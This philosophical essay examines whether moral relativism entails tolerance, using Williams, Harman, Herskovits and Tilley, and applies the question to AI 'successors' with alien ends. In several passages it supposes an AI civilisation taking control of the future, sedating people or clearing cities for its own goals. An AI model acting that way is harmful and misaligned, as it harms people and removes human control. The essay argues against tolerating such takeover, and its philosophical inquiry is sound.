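# Why moral relativism does not entail tolerance of AI successors' ends

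## What relativism, tolerance and alien ends mean here

Moral relativism is the view that actions are right or wrong only relative to some set of moral standards, and that no set is the single correct one. Many people infer from it that nobody may interfere with those who live by other values. By the same reasoning, humans would be wrong to resist AI systems that took control of the future and pursued ends humans do not share.

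The inference from relativism to tolerance is much older than AI. Many anthropologists adopted it in reaction to the colonial habit of ranking other peoples' morals below Europe's, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* recounts. In a 1947 statement to the United Nations on the planned declaration of human rights, the American Anthropological Association held that values are relative to the culture they come from and that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". Melville Herskovits, one of the association's leading figures, called relativism in practice a philosophy of tolerance. Philosophers mostly think the inference is a mistake, and Bernard Williams wrote a famous refutation of it, but it has a new use now that some writers propose handing the world over to AI. Whether it holds depends on what its terms mean, and nearly all of them are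 ambiguous.

### Descriptive, metaethical and normative claims

The Greek historian Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks at his court what he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers, as the Callatiae did. They answered that no sum would be enough. Darius then asked some Callatiae whether they would burn their dead fathers, as Greeks did, and the idea horrified them.

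People who discuss a case like this may have any of three kinds of claim in mind. Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that their disagreements matter more than their agreements. Fieldwork could refute it. Metaethical relativism (relativism, for short) is a claim about what makes moral judgments true or justified. On this view, "burning the dead is right" is true relative to the Greeks' framework and false relative to that of the Callatiae. A framework is the set of moral standards, held by a person or a group, to which a judgment is relative. Normative claims are about conduct, such as the claim that Darius ought to let both peoples treat their dead as they please. Someone could accept or reject that claim whatever they thought about the truth of moral judgments in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*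 (2004, revised June 2026) accordingly classes tolerance as a thesis that people often take relativism to imply, not as a kind of relativism.

Philosophers use similar labels for different kinds of relativism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "normative relativism" for the view that it is wrong to judge or interfere with cultures whose framework differs from one's own. In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman uses "normative moral relativism" for the view that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands, which does not itself forbid interference.

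Disagreement by itself does not establish metaethical relativism. People have held many views about how human beings came to exist, yet one account is correct. Relativists therefore usually add that some moral disagreements would survive any amount of information and good reasoning, and that the best explanation is that no framework-independent fact settles them. Harman compares moral judgments with judgments of height. George may be tall for a man and short for a basketball player, but it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall without some standard of comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism*, a relativist can likewise read "it is wrong to sell people as slaves" as an incomplete sentence that becomes true when completed with the United Nations' code of human rights and false when completed with the moral code of ancient Greece.

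None of this is the familiar point that the right thing to do varies with circumstances. Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary ought to drive on the right in France, but as Harman points out, a single principle covers both of them: drive on the side that law and custom lay down. Harman turns this into a test. Two people differ in the relativist's sense only if

1. one of them is subject to some moral demand,
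2. the other is not,
3. the other is subject to at least some moral demands, and
4. no further demand that applies to both explains the difference, given their situations.

Herodotus's story may well fail this test. If Greeks and Callatiae both accepted that a person should honour their father in the way their own people recognise, they differed about funerals much as Jack and Mary differ about roads.

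### Whose framework counts

A relativist still has to say whose framework determines whether an act is wrong when the person who acts and the person who judges have different ones. MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, "Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence"* (2009), a handout on a paper by the philosopher David Lyons, uses a case with three women. Claudia has an abortion. Alice judges that Claudia acted wrongly, and Barbara judges that she did not. Suppose the norms of Claudia's and Barbara's groups allow abortion and those of Alice's group condemn it.

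Under agent relativism, whether an act is wrong depends on the framework of whoever performs it. Only the norms of Claudia's group bear on what Claudia did, so she did nothing wrong, and Alice is mistaken even if she has reported her own group's norms accurately. Under appraiser relativism, it depends on the framework of whoever judges the act. Alice's verdict is then correct relative to her norms, and Barbara's verdict on the same act is correct relative to hers.

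That looks like a contradiction, though Lyons thinks this is mainly a problem for appraiser relativism. A relativist can avoid it by saying that Alice means "this violates the norms of my group" and Barbara means "this does not violate the norms of mine". Both statements can be true, but then Alice and Barbara are not disagreeing, although they think they are. Agent relativism avoids the contradiction only if each agent belongs to a single group. If Claudia belongs both to a church that condemns abortion and to a family that accepts it, agent relativism again implies conflicting verdicts on her act. Assessor relativism, a more recent view developed mainly by the philosopher John MacFarlane, makes the truth of a claim depend on the standards of whoever assesses it, even if that person is neither the agent nor the speaker.

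The choice between agent and appraiser relativism matters a good deal when the agent is an AI. Suppose an AI civilisation's moral standards approve of its taking control from humans. An agent relativist has to say that the AI does no wrong in taking control. An appraiser relativist with ordinary human standards can truly say, relative to those standards, that it does. But agent relativism also favours the humans in one respect. People who resist are agents too, so an agent relativist has to judge their resistance by their own standards rather than the AI's.

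### Tolerance and three things people confuse with it

To tolerate something is both to disapprove of it and to refrain from interfering with it. In *Defining Toleration*, Andrew Jason Cohen gives the example of someone who walks past a baseball game they have no interest in. This person is indifferent to the game, so they aren't tolerating it. They would have something to tolerate if the players were throwing the ball against their wall.

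Cohen's full definition has seven conditions. An agent must intentionally, and on principle, refrain from interfering with another person or that person's behaviour, which she opposes, while believing that she has the power to interfere. The condition about principle excludes a parent who lets a child go on smoking because stopping it is too much effort, but includes one who holds back so that the child can become an independent adult. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on toleration lists fear, weakness of will and the profit motive as reasons for restraint that have nothing to do with tolerance.

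The condition about power is disputed. For Cohen, people who hold back because they believe they have no choice are only enduring what they dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* agrees that compelled endurance is not tolerance, but it allows that a powerless minority can be tolerant if it would not suppress others even when it had the means. Humans facing an AI they could not stop would be in that minority's position. On Cohen's account, they could tolerate the AI if they wrongly believed they could stop it, but not if they knew they were powerless. On the encyclopedia's account, they could tolerate it even knowing they were powerless, if they would have left it alone even with the power to stop it. Neither account counts giving up because resistance is hopeless as tolerance, so an argument that resistance is hopeless does not support tolerance.

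Cohen reserves "toleration" for conduct and "tolerance" for an attitude or virtue. Writers on relativism mostly use "tolerance" for conduct, meaning a policy of not interfering, and the inference from relativism to tolerance requires that sense. In ordinary speech, though, the word covers at least four different responses, any of which Alice could make to Claudia.

*Withholding judgment.* Alice may decline to form a view on whether Claudia acted wrongly. Without disapproval there is nothing for her to tolerate.

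*Withholding criticism.* She may think the abortion wrong and keep quiet about it. Tolerance is compatible with this silence but does not require it. Cohen describes a man who tries to talk his sister out of an abortion but does not stop her when she leaves for the clinic. He may well be tolerating what she does, because rational persuasion is not interference.

*Not interfering.* Alice may say exactly what she thinks and leave Claudia free to go ahead. This is tolerance proper.

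Alice would be *actively yielding* if she owned a building that the clinic needed and signed it over. She would be giving up something of her own so that an end she opposes could go forward, which is much more than leaving Claudia alone.

An argument for one of these responses is not automatically an argument for the next. This is easy to miss with AI, because not interfering and yielding are unusually similar. Unlike Claudia's abortion, which leaves Alice's way of life unchanged, an AI takeover of the future would change the human way of life, and people who merely stood by would lose control as surely as people who handed it over. The two responses still differ before any takeover, when somebody has to build the AI, supply it with computing power and give it authority over things that humans now run. A duty not to interfere with an AI civilisation that already existed would not oblige anyone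 to do any of that.

### What it takes for relativism to entail tolerance

A premise entails a conclusion when there is no possible case in which the premise is true and the conclusion is false. "Claudia had an abortion" entails "Claudia was pregnant", while "Claudia's car was outside the clinic" at most makes that conclusion more likely. So one coherent case in which relativism is true and interference is permissible would show that relativism does not entail tolerance, no matter how many relativists are tolerant.

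An argument that fails in this way can often be repaired by adding a premise. If relativism together with some moral principle entails that humans may not resist, the conclusion depends partly on that principle, and people who reject the principle can accept relativism and still resist. Such a principle is a bridge premise, meaning that it connects a claim about the status of moral judgments to a claim about what people should do.

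There is good evidence that people associate relativism with tolerance, but an association between two ideas does not mean that one entails the other. In *Relativism or tolerance?*, Collier-Spruel and colleagues (2019) developed a separate questionnaire for each and gave them to nine samples, more than 3,200 people in all. Relativism and tolerance overlapped, but they were separable and related to different traits. People who scored higher on relativism tended to place less weight on moral values, whereas tolerance was strongly related to a broad range of moral values, both liberal and conservative. This counts against the view that tolerance is relativism put into practice.

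Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, found that onlookers make the same association. People rated relativists as more tolerant, more empathic and more desirable company than objectivists (those who think moral claims are true independently of anyone's standards), though they rated objectivists as more serious about morality. Moss and colleagues suggest that voicing relativism signals to others that one will put up with disagreement. If they are right, the inference from relativism to tolerance would feel compelling even if it were invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on moral relativism makes the general point that a psychological relationship does not show that there is a logical one.

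### Successors and alien ends

People may be most inclined towards relativism when the other party to a disagreement is least like them. *Folk Moral Relativism*, by Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, reports six studies in which people considered moral disagreements and said whether at least one side had to be wrong. When both parties came from the participants' own culture, most answers were objectivist. Answers became more relativist as the other party's way of life became more different from the participants' own. The most extreme case was the Pentars, an extraterrestrial species who care only about making pentagonal shapes.

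Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, dispute this reading. They argue that people are objectivists about harmful acts they perceive as unjust, and that participants assumed that the distant parties had not fully understood the acts. Moss and colleagues find the challenge convincing. If it is correct, the participants were picturing a mind that did not fully understand what a killing is, rather than one that understood and had no objection.

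A successor is an AI or AI civilisation that takes over control of the future from humans. It might care about exactly what humans care about. Its ends are alien if they are final goals (things it wants for their own sake) that humans do not share and would not come to share through better information or reasoning.

Suppose a successor sedates the whole population because it believes that people enjoy dreamless sleep more than anything else. It wants people to be happy but is mistaken about what makes them happy. If it learned the truth, it would no longer have a reason to sedate them. Now suppose that a successor with the Pentars' tastes clears cities to make room for pentagons. It may know what the inhabitants feel and what they lose, and no fact about them or about pentagons would bring the two sides to agree. Harman's conditions for a relativist disagreement are just as strict, since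 neither judgment may rest on a factual mistake, a failure to appreciate the facts or bad reasoning.

The mistake can also be on the human side, when people recoil from a successor's goal because they misunderstand it. If they would adopt the goal after learning more, it was unfamiliar to them rather than alien. Telling unfamiliar goals from alien ones could be very hard in practice. Even among humans, a quarrel that looks moral often turns out to rest on different beliefs about God or about consequences.

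A successor might also have ends but no morality. It could want pentagons without holding that it ought to make them, or that those who prevent it do wrong. Harman's first and third conditions together require that each party be subject to some moral demand, so a disagreement with a successor subject to none would fail the test. An agent relativist who wanted to judge such a successor by its own moral framework would find that it has none. The inference from relativism to non-resistance concerns those who live by other values, and it tacitly assumes that a successor's goals are values in that sense.

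## Human sacrifice among the Ashanti and the Aztecs: Williams's argument

Some colonial officials inferred non-interference from relativism, and acted on it, before philosophers examined the inference. Bernard Williams (1972), in *Interlude: Relativism*, reports that it was popular with liberal colonialists, notably British administrators in places such as West Africa, where white people held no land. An administrator who believed that the customs of the people he governed were right for them had a reason to leave those customs alone. Williams considers the doctrine muddled but allows that it may have done some good there. He adds that modern African nationalists might well deplore it as tribalist and conservative.

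### Benedict, Herskovits and the 1947 Statement

In the United States the view came mainly from the anthropologist Franz Boas and his students, among them Ruth Benedict and Melville Herskovits, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Benedict's *Patterns of Culture* (1934) brought the idea to a wide public. She wrote of "equally valid patterns of life", a phrase Steven Lukes quotes in *Relativism: Cognitive and Moral* (1974). In her most widely quoted passage, according to the encyclopedia article "Patterns of Culture", she retells a story she heard from an elderly Native American man. He said that at the start of the world the creator gave each people a cup to drink from the river of life, and that his own people's cup was now broken. Benedict openly urged her readers to be more tolerant and generous towards peoples with different values.

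Herskovits turned this attitude into an argument, which the *Bagish Lecture* sets out. He argued that because there are no absolute values, and nobody can demonstrate that one people's morals are more valid than another's, we ought to tolerate and respect other cultures. He also defined cultural relativism as a philosophy that stresses the dignity of every body of custom and the need to tolerate conventions unlike one's own. Because this definition already includes tolerance, a reader could easily miss that the last step of the argument needs defending.

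Herskovits soon applied it in a reply to UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, which was surveying opinion on human rights in 1947 while a UN commission under Eleanor Roosevelt prepared a universal declaration on the subject. His reply became the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947). It appeared under the name of the association's executive board, but the association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) explains that Herskovits wrote it in a personal capacity and that it only later came to represent something like an official position.

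Herskovits asked the commission to include in the declaration people's right "to live in terms of their own traditions". He thought that only then could anyone define the rights and duties of human groups towards each other. He wanted to know how a declaration could apply to all human beings without being a list of rights conceived in the values of Western Europe and America. As the association later described it, he feared that "universal" rights would contain European and American ideas about the individual and private property, and would serve imperial purposes.

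Herskovits gave three reasons. First, individuals develop their personalities through the culture of their society, so respecting individuals requires respecting their cultures. Second, science had discovered no technique for ranking cultures. Third, standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so to the extent that a declaration draws on one culture's moral code, it would not apply to mankind as a whole. He was responding to the colonial record. Europeans and Americans had used the "white man's burden" to excuse economic exploitation and to deny millions of people control of their own affairs, and in some places they had exterminated whole populations. Herskovits also pointed out that some of the men who wrote the American Declaration of Independence owned slaves. He thought drafting a list of rights had been fairly simple for them because they were writing for a single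 society.

The history gives us strong reason to distrust outsiders who claim to know better, but the philosophical argument is much weaker. If no technique exists for ranking cultures, we cannot rank a culture that respects its neighbours above one that despises them. Herskovits also called for "world-wide standards of freedom and justice", based on the principle that people are free when they live as their own society defines freedom. A worldwide standard is hard to reconcile with his claim that every standard is relative to some culture.

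Herskovits noticed that some governments oppress their own citizens or conquer weaker peoples. He answered that the political system is only a small part of a culture, and that one might appeal to a people's underlying values to restrain its government. That works only if those values oppose conquest. If they supported it, Herskovits would have had to either tolerate conquest or condemn it by a standard the people did not share.

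### Wrong for whom?

Williams's attack on this way of thinking takes up six pages of his introductory book *Morality*. He calls relativism "the anthropologist's heresy" and suggests that even moral philosophers may never have put forward anything more absurd. What he actually examines is the version that he calls vulgar, on the ground that it is both the most distinctive and the most influential. It consists of three propositions:

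1. "Right" means, and can only coherently mean, "right for a given society".
2. "Right for a given society" has a functionalist sense: roughly, a practice is right for a society if it helps that society to keep going.
3. Therefore it is wrong for people in one society to condemn the values of another society, or to interfere with them.

Functionalists in anthropology explain customs by how they help a society function. On this view, circumcision could be right in one society and not in another, depending on whether the society needs it to function.

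By proposition 1, "wrong" has to be short for "wrong for" some society or other, but proposition 3 uses the word without specifying a society. Suppose British officials are considering whether to stop human sacrifice among the Ashanti, a people of what is now Ghana. If it would be wrong for them to interfere, for which society would it be wrong?

If the answer is Britain, proposition 3 means that British society will work better if it leaves the Ashanti alone. Williams thinks a vulgar relativist is entitled to claim no more than this. He points out that people certainly mean more than this when they say Britain had no business interfering, and that the claim is "very dubiously true" anyway. An imperial power can often suppress a custom abroad without much effect on life at home.

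A defender might answer that interference would be wrong for the Ashanti, because it would damage Ashanti society. That may well be true, but it does not tell the officials what they should do. A vulgar relativist can only tell them what is good for one society or another. To get from "this would damage the Ashanti" to "we ought not to do it", the defender needs a principle that societies ought not to damage each other. But then we have to ask whether that "ought" also means only what is good for some society.

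The answer "every society" also fails. Proposition 3 would then mean that no society ever functions better by interfering with another, and any empire that has prospered by taking tribute is a counterexample.

People who assert proposition 3 mean that interference is wrong in a non-relative sense. Proposition 1 rules out that sense of "wrong", so a vulgar relativist who asserts both is inconsistent.

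Williams also explains why so many people fail to notice the error. They begin with the claim that human sacrifice was "right for" the Ashanti, take this to mean that human sacrifice was right among the Ashanti, and then conclude that human sacrifice among the Ashanti was right, meaning that we had no business interfering with it. The wording hardly changes, but the first claim is about how a practice fitted into Ashanti life, and the last is the speaker's own verdict on the killing of people who happened to be in Ashanti territory. The middle claim is ambiguous, so a person can accept it in one sense and draw conclusions from it in the other. The error is easier to see with prices. A yacht may be cheap for a billionaire, and perhaps counts as cheap among billionaires, but that does not make it cheap.

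This charge of inconsistency depends on proposition 1, a strong claim about what "right" means, but Williams's second charge does not. He thinks the central confusion of relativism is the attempt to "conjure" a non-relative principle about how societies should treat each other out of the mere fact that their values differ. Societies with ultimate moral disagreements can also disagree about what attitude to take to other people's morals. Some believe they should leave strangers to their own ways, and others believe they must convert them. The fact that they differ gives no reason to side with the first kind.

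This charge is the more useful of the two for thinking about AI successors, because it applies even to someone who has no theory about the meaning of "right". If humans and a successor have different frameworks, those frameworks will probably differ on whether humans may resist, so the difference between them cannot settle that question.

### What it means for a society to survive

A colonial administrator might worry less about the meaning of "wrong" than about Ashanti society falling apart if anyone interfered with its customs. Williams thinks functionalist claims of this kind face a dilemma, because it is unclear what "a society" is.

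If we identify a society partly by its values, then it is true by definition that Ashanti society cannot survive the loss of its values, since a group with certain values stops being a group with those values when it gives them up. We learn nothing from this about whether ending human sacrifice would harm anyone.

The other option is to say that a society survives if certain people survive and have descendants. On this definition, the claim that a society needs a practice to survive has real content, but it is often false. The Ashanti could stop sacrificing people and go on living and having children, and so could the people they would have sacrificed. Williams's own example is that some Welsh nationalists speak of the Welsh language as a condition of the survival of Welsh society, and give the impression that forgetting Welsh would be "literally lethal".

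Later critics made the related objection that Benedict had represented cultures as more self-contained and harmonious than they are. Someone who pictures a culture as a single cup will naturally think it either stays whole or breaks.

Williams accepts that some functionalist claims are both informative and possibly true. A practice that looks isolated may be connected to much else in a society, so that discouraging it causes far more social change than anyone expected. People may also physically survive the loss of their institutions, but be left uprooted and without hope. If social scientists established something like this about a particular society, it would be extremely important to anyone deciding whether to interfere. But Williams insists that such findings "cannot take over the work of deciding what to do". An official who learns that banning sacrifice would demoralise a generation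 still has to weigh that against the victims' lives.

Williams also complains that people who discuss these questions rarely say who is supposed to be deciding what. He offers two realistic situations, conflict and control. His example of conflict is other countries confronting Nazi Germany. For control, he deliberately avoids colonialism and uses the central government of Ghana dealing with what remained of traditional Ashanti society. Functionalist findings would not settle what to do in either situation. That Nazi society needed its values to remain Nazi society would have been no objection to fighting it. And sometimes the main issue is whether a group should count as a separate society at all, or whether its future belongs with that of a larger one. Williams mentions black people in the United States as an example.

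### Cortez's men and the burglar

So far the argument has been about what relativists can consistently assert. Williams also thinks they misdescribe what it is like to have a morality.

Williams argues that it is difficult to treat a morality as applying only within a group. Every morality contains some element of universality. The rules of a tribal morality may cover only members of the tribe, but over time they come to cover persons as such. He also argues that a morality can only function in a society if people internalise certain reactions and motives very deeply. Someone brought up to be appalled by the killing of captives cannot stop feeling this way on meeting human beings from another society. Williams considers "When in Rome do as the Romans do" at best a principle of etiquette.

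Williams grants that travel can rightly change a person's moral reactions. A traveller may stop regarding some matter as a moral one at all, or may realise that what looked like a familiar wrong is really something different. A missionary who saw the husbands in a polygamous society as seedy bigamists, for example, would have misunderstood what he was looking at. But Williams denies that these are the only correct reactions to unfamiliar conduct. The claim that people must always adapt, even to practices they find inhuman, is itself a particular moral view, and he thinks it is implausible.

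Williams's main example comes from Bernal Díaz, who went to Mexico with Hernán Cortez and described how the Spaniards felt when they found the temples where the Aztecs sacrificed people. Cortez's men were not sensitive moralists, but they were horrified. Williams thinks it would be absurd to call this reaction merely parochial or self-righteous. He takes it as a sign that they regarded the Aztecs "as men rather than as wild animals", though their conduct did not always show this. This is the opposite of what the tolerant anthropologist assumes. Being morally horrified by what somebody does means treating them as a person who could and should have acted differently. People may be terrified of a jaguar that kills a child, but they are not morally horrified by it.

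The example shows how odd it would be to tell Cortez's men that the variation in values made their reaction irrational. It does not show that their reaction was correct. A relativist can accept nearly all of this argument, since an appraiser relativist holds that people judge others by their own standards, as Cortez's men did.

"Every society has its own standards" may be a useful maxim for studying societies, Williams says, and a painless one, since the student does not have to do anything. But Cortez, faced with human sacrifice, had to decide what to do about it. A common reply is that it was none of his business, because the Spaniards had no right to be in Mexico.

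Williams has two answers. The first is that "they had no right to be there" is necessarily a non-relative moral judgment, so a relativist is not entitled to it. This seems too strong. Somebody could mean that the Spaniards had no right to be there by the speaker's own standards, or even by the Spaniards' standards, since Christians disapprove of theft. Williams is right only about speakers who mean that the invasion was wrong whatever anybody's standards are, though that is probably what most people who say it mean.

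His second answer is better. Even if the Spaniards had no right to be in Mexico, we need moral argument to work out what follows from that. Suppose a burglar breaks into a house and finds the owner trying to murder somebody. The burglar is plainly not morally obliged to stand by just because he is trespassing. So having no right to be in a place does not settle what someone may do if they find a killing under way there.

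The example is limited because the burglar and the owner presumably share a morality in which what the owner is doing is murder, whereas an Aztec priest would have denied that a sacrifice was murder. An agent relativist, who judges the priest by the priest's own framework, could therefore accept the verdict about the burglar and reject the comparison. But Williams is only answering the objection about trespass, and the comparison works for that purpose. It also justifies very little, since the burglar may stop the murder but doesn't gain a right to the house by doing so.

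Williams calls it obvious that many people have interfered with other societies when they should not have, that they have done so without understanding, and that they have often been more brutal than what they were trying to stop. He concludes only that it cannot follow from the nature of morality that no society ought ever to interfere with another, or that people who meet another society's practices ought, if they are rational, to accept them.

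### Which relativism Williams refutes

Three years later Gilbert Harman complained about arguments of this kind. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) he accuses most critics of relativism of a strategy of dissuasive definition, meaning that they define the view as an inconsistent one and then have no trouble refuting it. His example is a definition on which a relativist believes both that

(a) there are no universal moral principles, and

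(b) everyone ought to act in accordance with the principles of their own group,

where (b) is supposed to be a universal moral principle. A footnote names Williams's chapter, along with a book by the philosopher Marcus Singer. Harman agrees that this version of relativism fails. He sees no reason to conclude that a relativist cannot find a better definition.

This is not quite an accurate description of Williams. Under Harman's (b), people ought to follow their own group's principles, whereas under Williams's proposition 3 they ought to leave other groups alone, and the two can conflict. If their group's principles required Cortez's men to end human sacrifice, they ought to have ended it according to (b) and left it alone according to proposition 3. But the mistake has the same structure in both cases, because someone denies that any moral principle holds for everyone and then lays down a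 principle that is supposed to.

Harman's complaint is partly fair. Williams says he will discuss only the vulgar form of relativism, but then writes of "the central confusion of relativism" as though there were no other form. A reader could easily think he had refuted the whole family of views. Still, Herskovits, who wrote tolerance into his definition of relativism, held a view very close to the vulgar form, so Williams did not invent his target.

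Herskovits's position is very close to vulgar relativism as Williams describes it, but not identical, because Herskovits was not a functionalist. According to the encyclopedia entry *Herskovits, Melville Jean*, he was always critical of applied anthropology and disagreed with much of the British work in Africa. When he set out his position in 1938, Bronisław Malinowski published a rejoinder defending functionalism and the use of anthropology in administration. Vulgar relativism thus combines Malinowski's functionalism with Herskovits's principled tolerance.

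A relativist who rejects proposition 2, as Herskovits would have, avoids all of Williams's objections about survival and the Welsh language. Propositions 1 and 3 still conflict, since they do so however one understands "right for a given society". But the relativist can now fall back on a more attractive weaker claim. Instead of claiming that leaving the Ashanti alone would be useful to Britain, they can claim that interference is wrong by British standards, which makes tolerance a relative duty. Most attempts to repair the inference begin with this claim.

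Harman's relativism includes nothing like proposition 3. He calls it "a soberly logical thesis", as quoted in Lomasky's *Harman's Moral Relativism*. Harman holds that judgments about whether it was wrong of someone to do something are incomplete in the same way as judgments of height, and need some agreement among people to complete them. He neither affirms nor denies that some moralities may be objectively better than others. None of this implies a rule about how to treat foreigners, just as the point about height implies no rule about how to treat tall people.

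Harman argued in 1978 that relativists can coherently believe people are subject only to the moral principles they themselves accept. This belief may seem to impose one universal demand, that everyone live by the principles they accept. But there is a good case for agreeing with Harman, because an account of who is subject to which demands need not itself be a demand. The rules of chess bind only people who are playing chess, but that is a fact about the rules, and nobody has to obey it. Proposition 3 cannot be defended this way, because it is explicitly a demand about how people should behave.

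The philosopher Jack Meiland replied to Williams in the journal *Mind* in 1979 but did not try to rescue the vulgar view. According to Edward's (2026) summary in *Bernard Williams secondary literature summaries*, Meiland restates the charge of inconsistency and criticises the relativism that Williams himself later adopted, which holds that some ways of life are too remote from ours for us to appraise.

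Williams shows that it is inconsistent to claim both that "right" can only mean "right for a given society" and that a duty of non-interference holds for every society. Giving up either claim removes the inconsistency. Harman keeps a form of relativism but drops the duty, while others can accept a duty of tolerance without being relativists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who believe in objective moral truths typically deny that they must interfere with every society they think is in the wrong, and that they can draw on the arguments for toleration in the liberal tradition of Locke and Mill. An official who was certain that human sacrifice was wrong everywhere could still have decided against sending troops to stop it if he expected the troops to kill more people than the priests did.

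The anthropologists also changed their minds. In 1999 a majority of the American Anthropological Association's members voted for a new declaration, which took the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights as its baseline and also defended human difference. In it, the association accepted a responsibility "to protest and oppose" whenever any society denies people, including its own members, the opportunity to realise their humanity.

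## The Tatar slave raids: attempts to repair the inference

Relativists avoid the contradiction Williams found if they claim only that interference is wrong by the standards of some framework, such as the British one. According to *Relativism and Tolerance Revisited* (Ressler 2008), the philosopher Thomas Bennigson gave Williams an answer of this kind in 1999. But a relative duty of tolerance applies only where a framework contains it, and relativism does not determine what any framework contains.

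### Two frameworks and one widow

Suppose that on a certain island, when a man dies, his family burns his widow. Two peoples, all of them relativists, live within sailing distance, one to the west and one to the east. The western framework includes a rule that people should leave strangers to their own customs, and the eastern framework includes a rule that people should rescue anyone who is about to be killed. A man on the island dies, and both peoples could sail there to save his widow.

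An agent relativist judges each people by its own framework, so the westerners ought to stay at home and the easterners ought to sail. For an appraiser relativist, the verdict depends on who is judging, so a westerner can truly say that the easterners do wrong by sailing, and an easterner that the westerners do wrong by staying at home. On either version, the easterners can believe without contradiction that their rule is correct only relative to their own framework and that the islanders' framework permits the burning, and still sail.

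This is a coherent case in which relativism is true and interference is permissible, so relativism does not entail tolerance. The westerners are equally consistent, so relativism does not entail intolerance either.

A defender of the inference might think that the easterners should be less willing to act on their rule once they realise it is only one among many. Perhaps they should, but "do not enforce a rule on people who do not accept it" is a further moral rule, and the easterners' framework does not include it. If the defender replies that every decent framework includes it, the argument now rests on a view about what makes a framework decent.

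### What the Tatars could not impose

Philosophers often reach the same result with a shorter argument. If relativism is true, they say, an act is right if and only if it is customary in the agent's society. So wherever intolerance is customary, it is right. Tilley (1994), in *Cultural Relativism and Tolerance*, agrees that relativism does not entail tolerance but thinks this argument is unsound.

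Tilley objects to the words "if and only if". A relativist can make the weaker claim that an act is right *only if* it is customary. He compares the claim that being a bachelor is relative to marital status. People who say this mean that being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor, not that it is sufficient, since widows and five-year-olds are also unmarried. If custom is likewise only a necessary condition of rightness, a custom of intolerance does not guarantee that intolerance is right. The weaker claim is also more plausible, because it does not imply that we can find out what is right in a society by taking a poll. Tilley admits that relativists such as Herskovits sometimes wrote as if they held the stronger claim, but he thinks critics should address the better version.

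Tilley is right about the stock objection, but his point doesn't affect the case of the widow. That case requires only that an intolerant custom *could* be right, which the weaker claim allows. To derive tolerance from the weaker claim, a relativist would have to identify a further condition of rightness and show that intolerant customs always fail it.

Tilley then reconstructs the reasoning that he thinks attracts people to the inference:

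1. If relativism is true, we can't impose our morality on the people of other cultures.
2. So we must refrain from imposing our morality on them.
3. To refrain from imposing our morality on others is to be tolerant of them.
4. So relativism requires us to be tolerant of the people of other cultures.

The trouble is the word "impose". Tilley finds three things that "we can't impose our morality on them" might mean:

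- *Asserting.* We can't take a duty that our own people have, say that those people have it too, and be confident of saying something true.
- *Forcing.* We can't make them comply with a moral demand simply because our own people are subject to it.
- *Victimising.* We can't harm innocent people as a result of our moral views. Humans do this to animals, for example, when they kill them for food because they believe that it is permissible.

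Tilley's main example of victimising is the slave raids of the seventeenth-century Crimean Tatars. The Tatars thought it permissible to enslave Russians and Cossacks, so they raided them every year and sold the captives throughout the Ottoman empire. Tilley supposes that some Tatars even considered the raids a duty and joined them to do their share.

A raider like this could accept relativism. He would agree that "Tatars are obliged to go on raids" is true and that "Russians are obliged to go on raids" is false. So he can't impose his morality on the Russians in the sense of truly asserting that they share his duties. But he wants to sell the Russians, not to make that assertion, and nothing he has conceded about the truth of moral judgments gives him a reason to stop.

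Step 1 is true only if "imposing" means asserting, but step 3 is plausible only if it means forcing and victimising, so the argument relies on two different meanings of the word. Tilley remarks in passing that even the move from step 1 to step 2 is invalid, which is easy to see when "imposing" means asserting. Relativism might make it impossible to say something truly without giving anyone a duty to keep quiet.

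The successor could equally be in the raider's position, though we usually imagine it as the stranger whom humans must decide whether to tolerate. A successor that wanted the land under our cities for pentagons could accept relativism, agree that humans have no duty to make pentagons, and clear the cities anyway. People who hope a relativist AI would leave humans alone rely on the same bad argument as people who think relativist humans must leave the AI alone.

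Tilley defines relativism by the norms of the agent's society, which makes it a form of agent relativism. By Tatar norms, the raiders do nothing wrong. A Cossack who accepted this kind of relativism could therefore not say that he was fighting the Tatars because they were violating their duties, though he could still say that he was fighting them because they were carrying off his children.

### Inside and outside a morality

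People often take relativists to hold that one moral system is as good as another, and this phrase causes similar trouble. The philosopher Geoffrey Harrison examined the phrase in a 1976 article, "Relativism and Tolerance", which Ressler considers the clearest analysis of the question. Harrison distinguishes observers, who describe moral systems from outside, from participants, who use one.

An observer who calls two moral systems equally good is making a claim about their formal features, such as that both are consistent or that neither follows from the facts. A system's consistency doesn't oblige anyone to tolerate it. If a participant says the same thing, it is a moral claim, and few participants could sincerely make it, since adopting a morality means rejecting whatever is incompatible with it in rival moralities. The inference to tolerance looks valid to people who accept "equally good"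 in the observer's sense and then act on it as participants. For Harrison, relativism is an observer's theory, and whether to be tolerant is a question for participants. Relativists who recommend tolerance may be right to do so, but they are then making a moral judgement as participants.

Harrison's main example counts against the argument that relativism supports tolerance because it leaves nobody entitled to decide between rival systems. In the example, a doctor has to decide whether to give a blood transfusion to a child whose parents object on religious grounds. The doctor can't avoid taking a moral position by letting the parents decide, because deferring to them is one of the options the doctor is deciding between. Humans who deferred to a successor would likewise be making a moral decision about everybody.

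Harrison assumes a strict separation of facts and values, and admitted that he was being dogmatic about it. Ressler tries to reach the same conclusion without that assumption. Ressler grants for the sake of argument, while doubting it, that people who recognise that rival systems are on an equal footing must respond in a way that reflects this equality. They could still do so in several ways. Someone who welcomed the equality would treat all systems as equally good. Someone who deplored it might treat them all as equally bad, their own included, and end in apathy or contempt. Someone who was neutral about it might think of the systems as rivals on a level playing field, much as athletes can regard their opponents as worthy, even as friends, and still do their best to defeat them.

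Ressler counts the first of these responses as tolerance, which seems too generous. A person who came to regard every moral system as equally good, including one that permits slave raids, would no longer disapprove of the raids and so would have nothing to tolerate.

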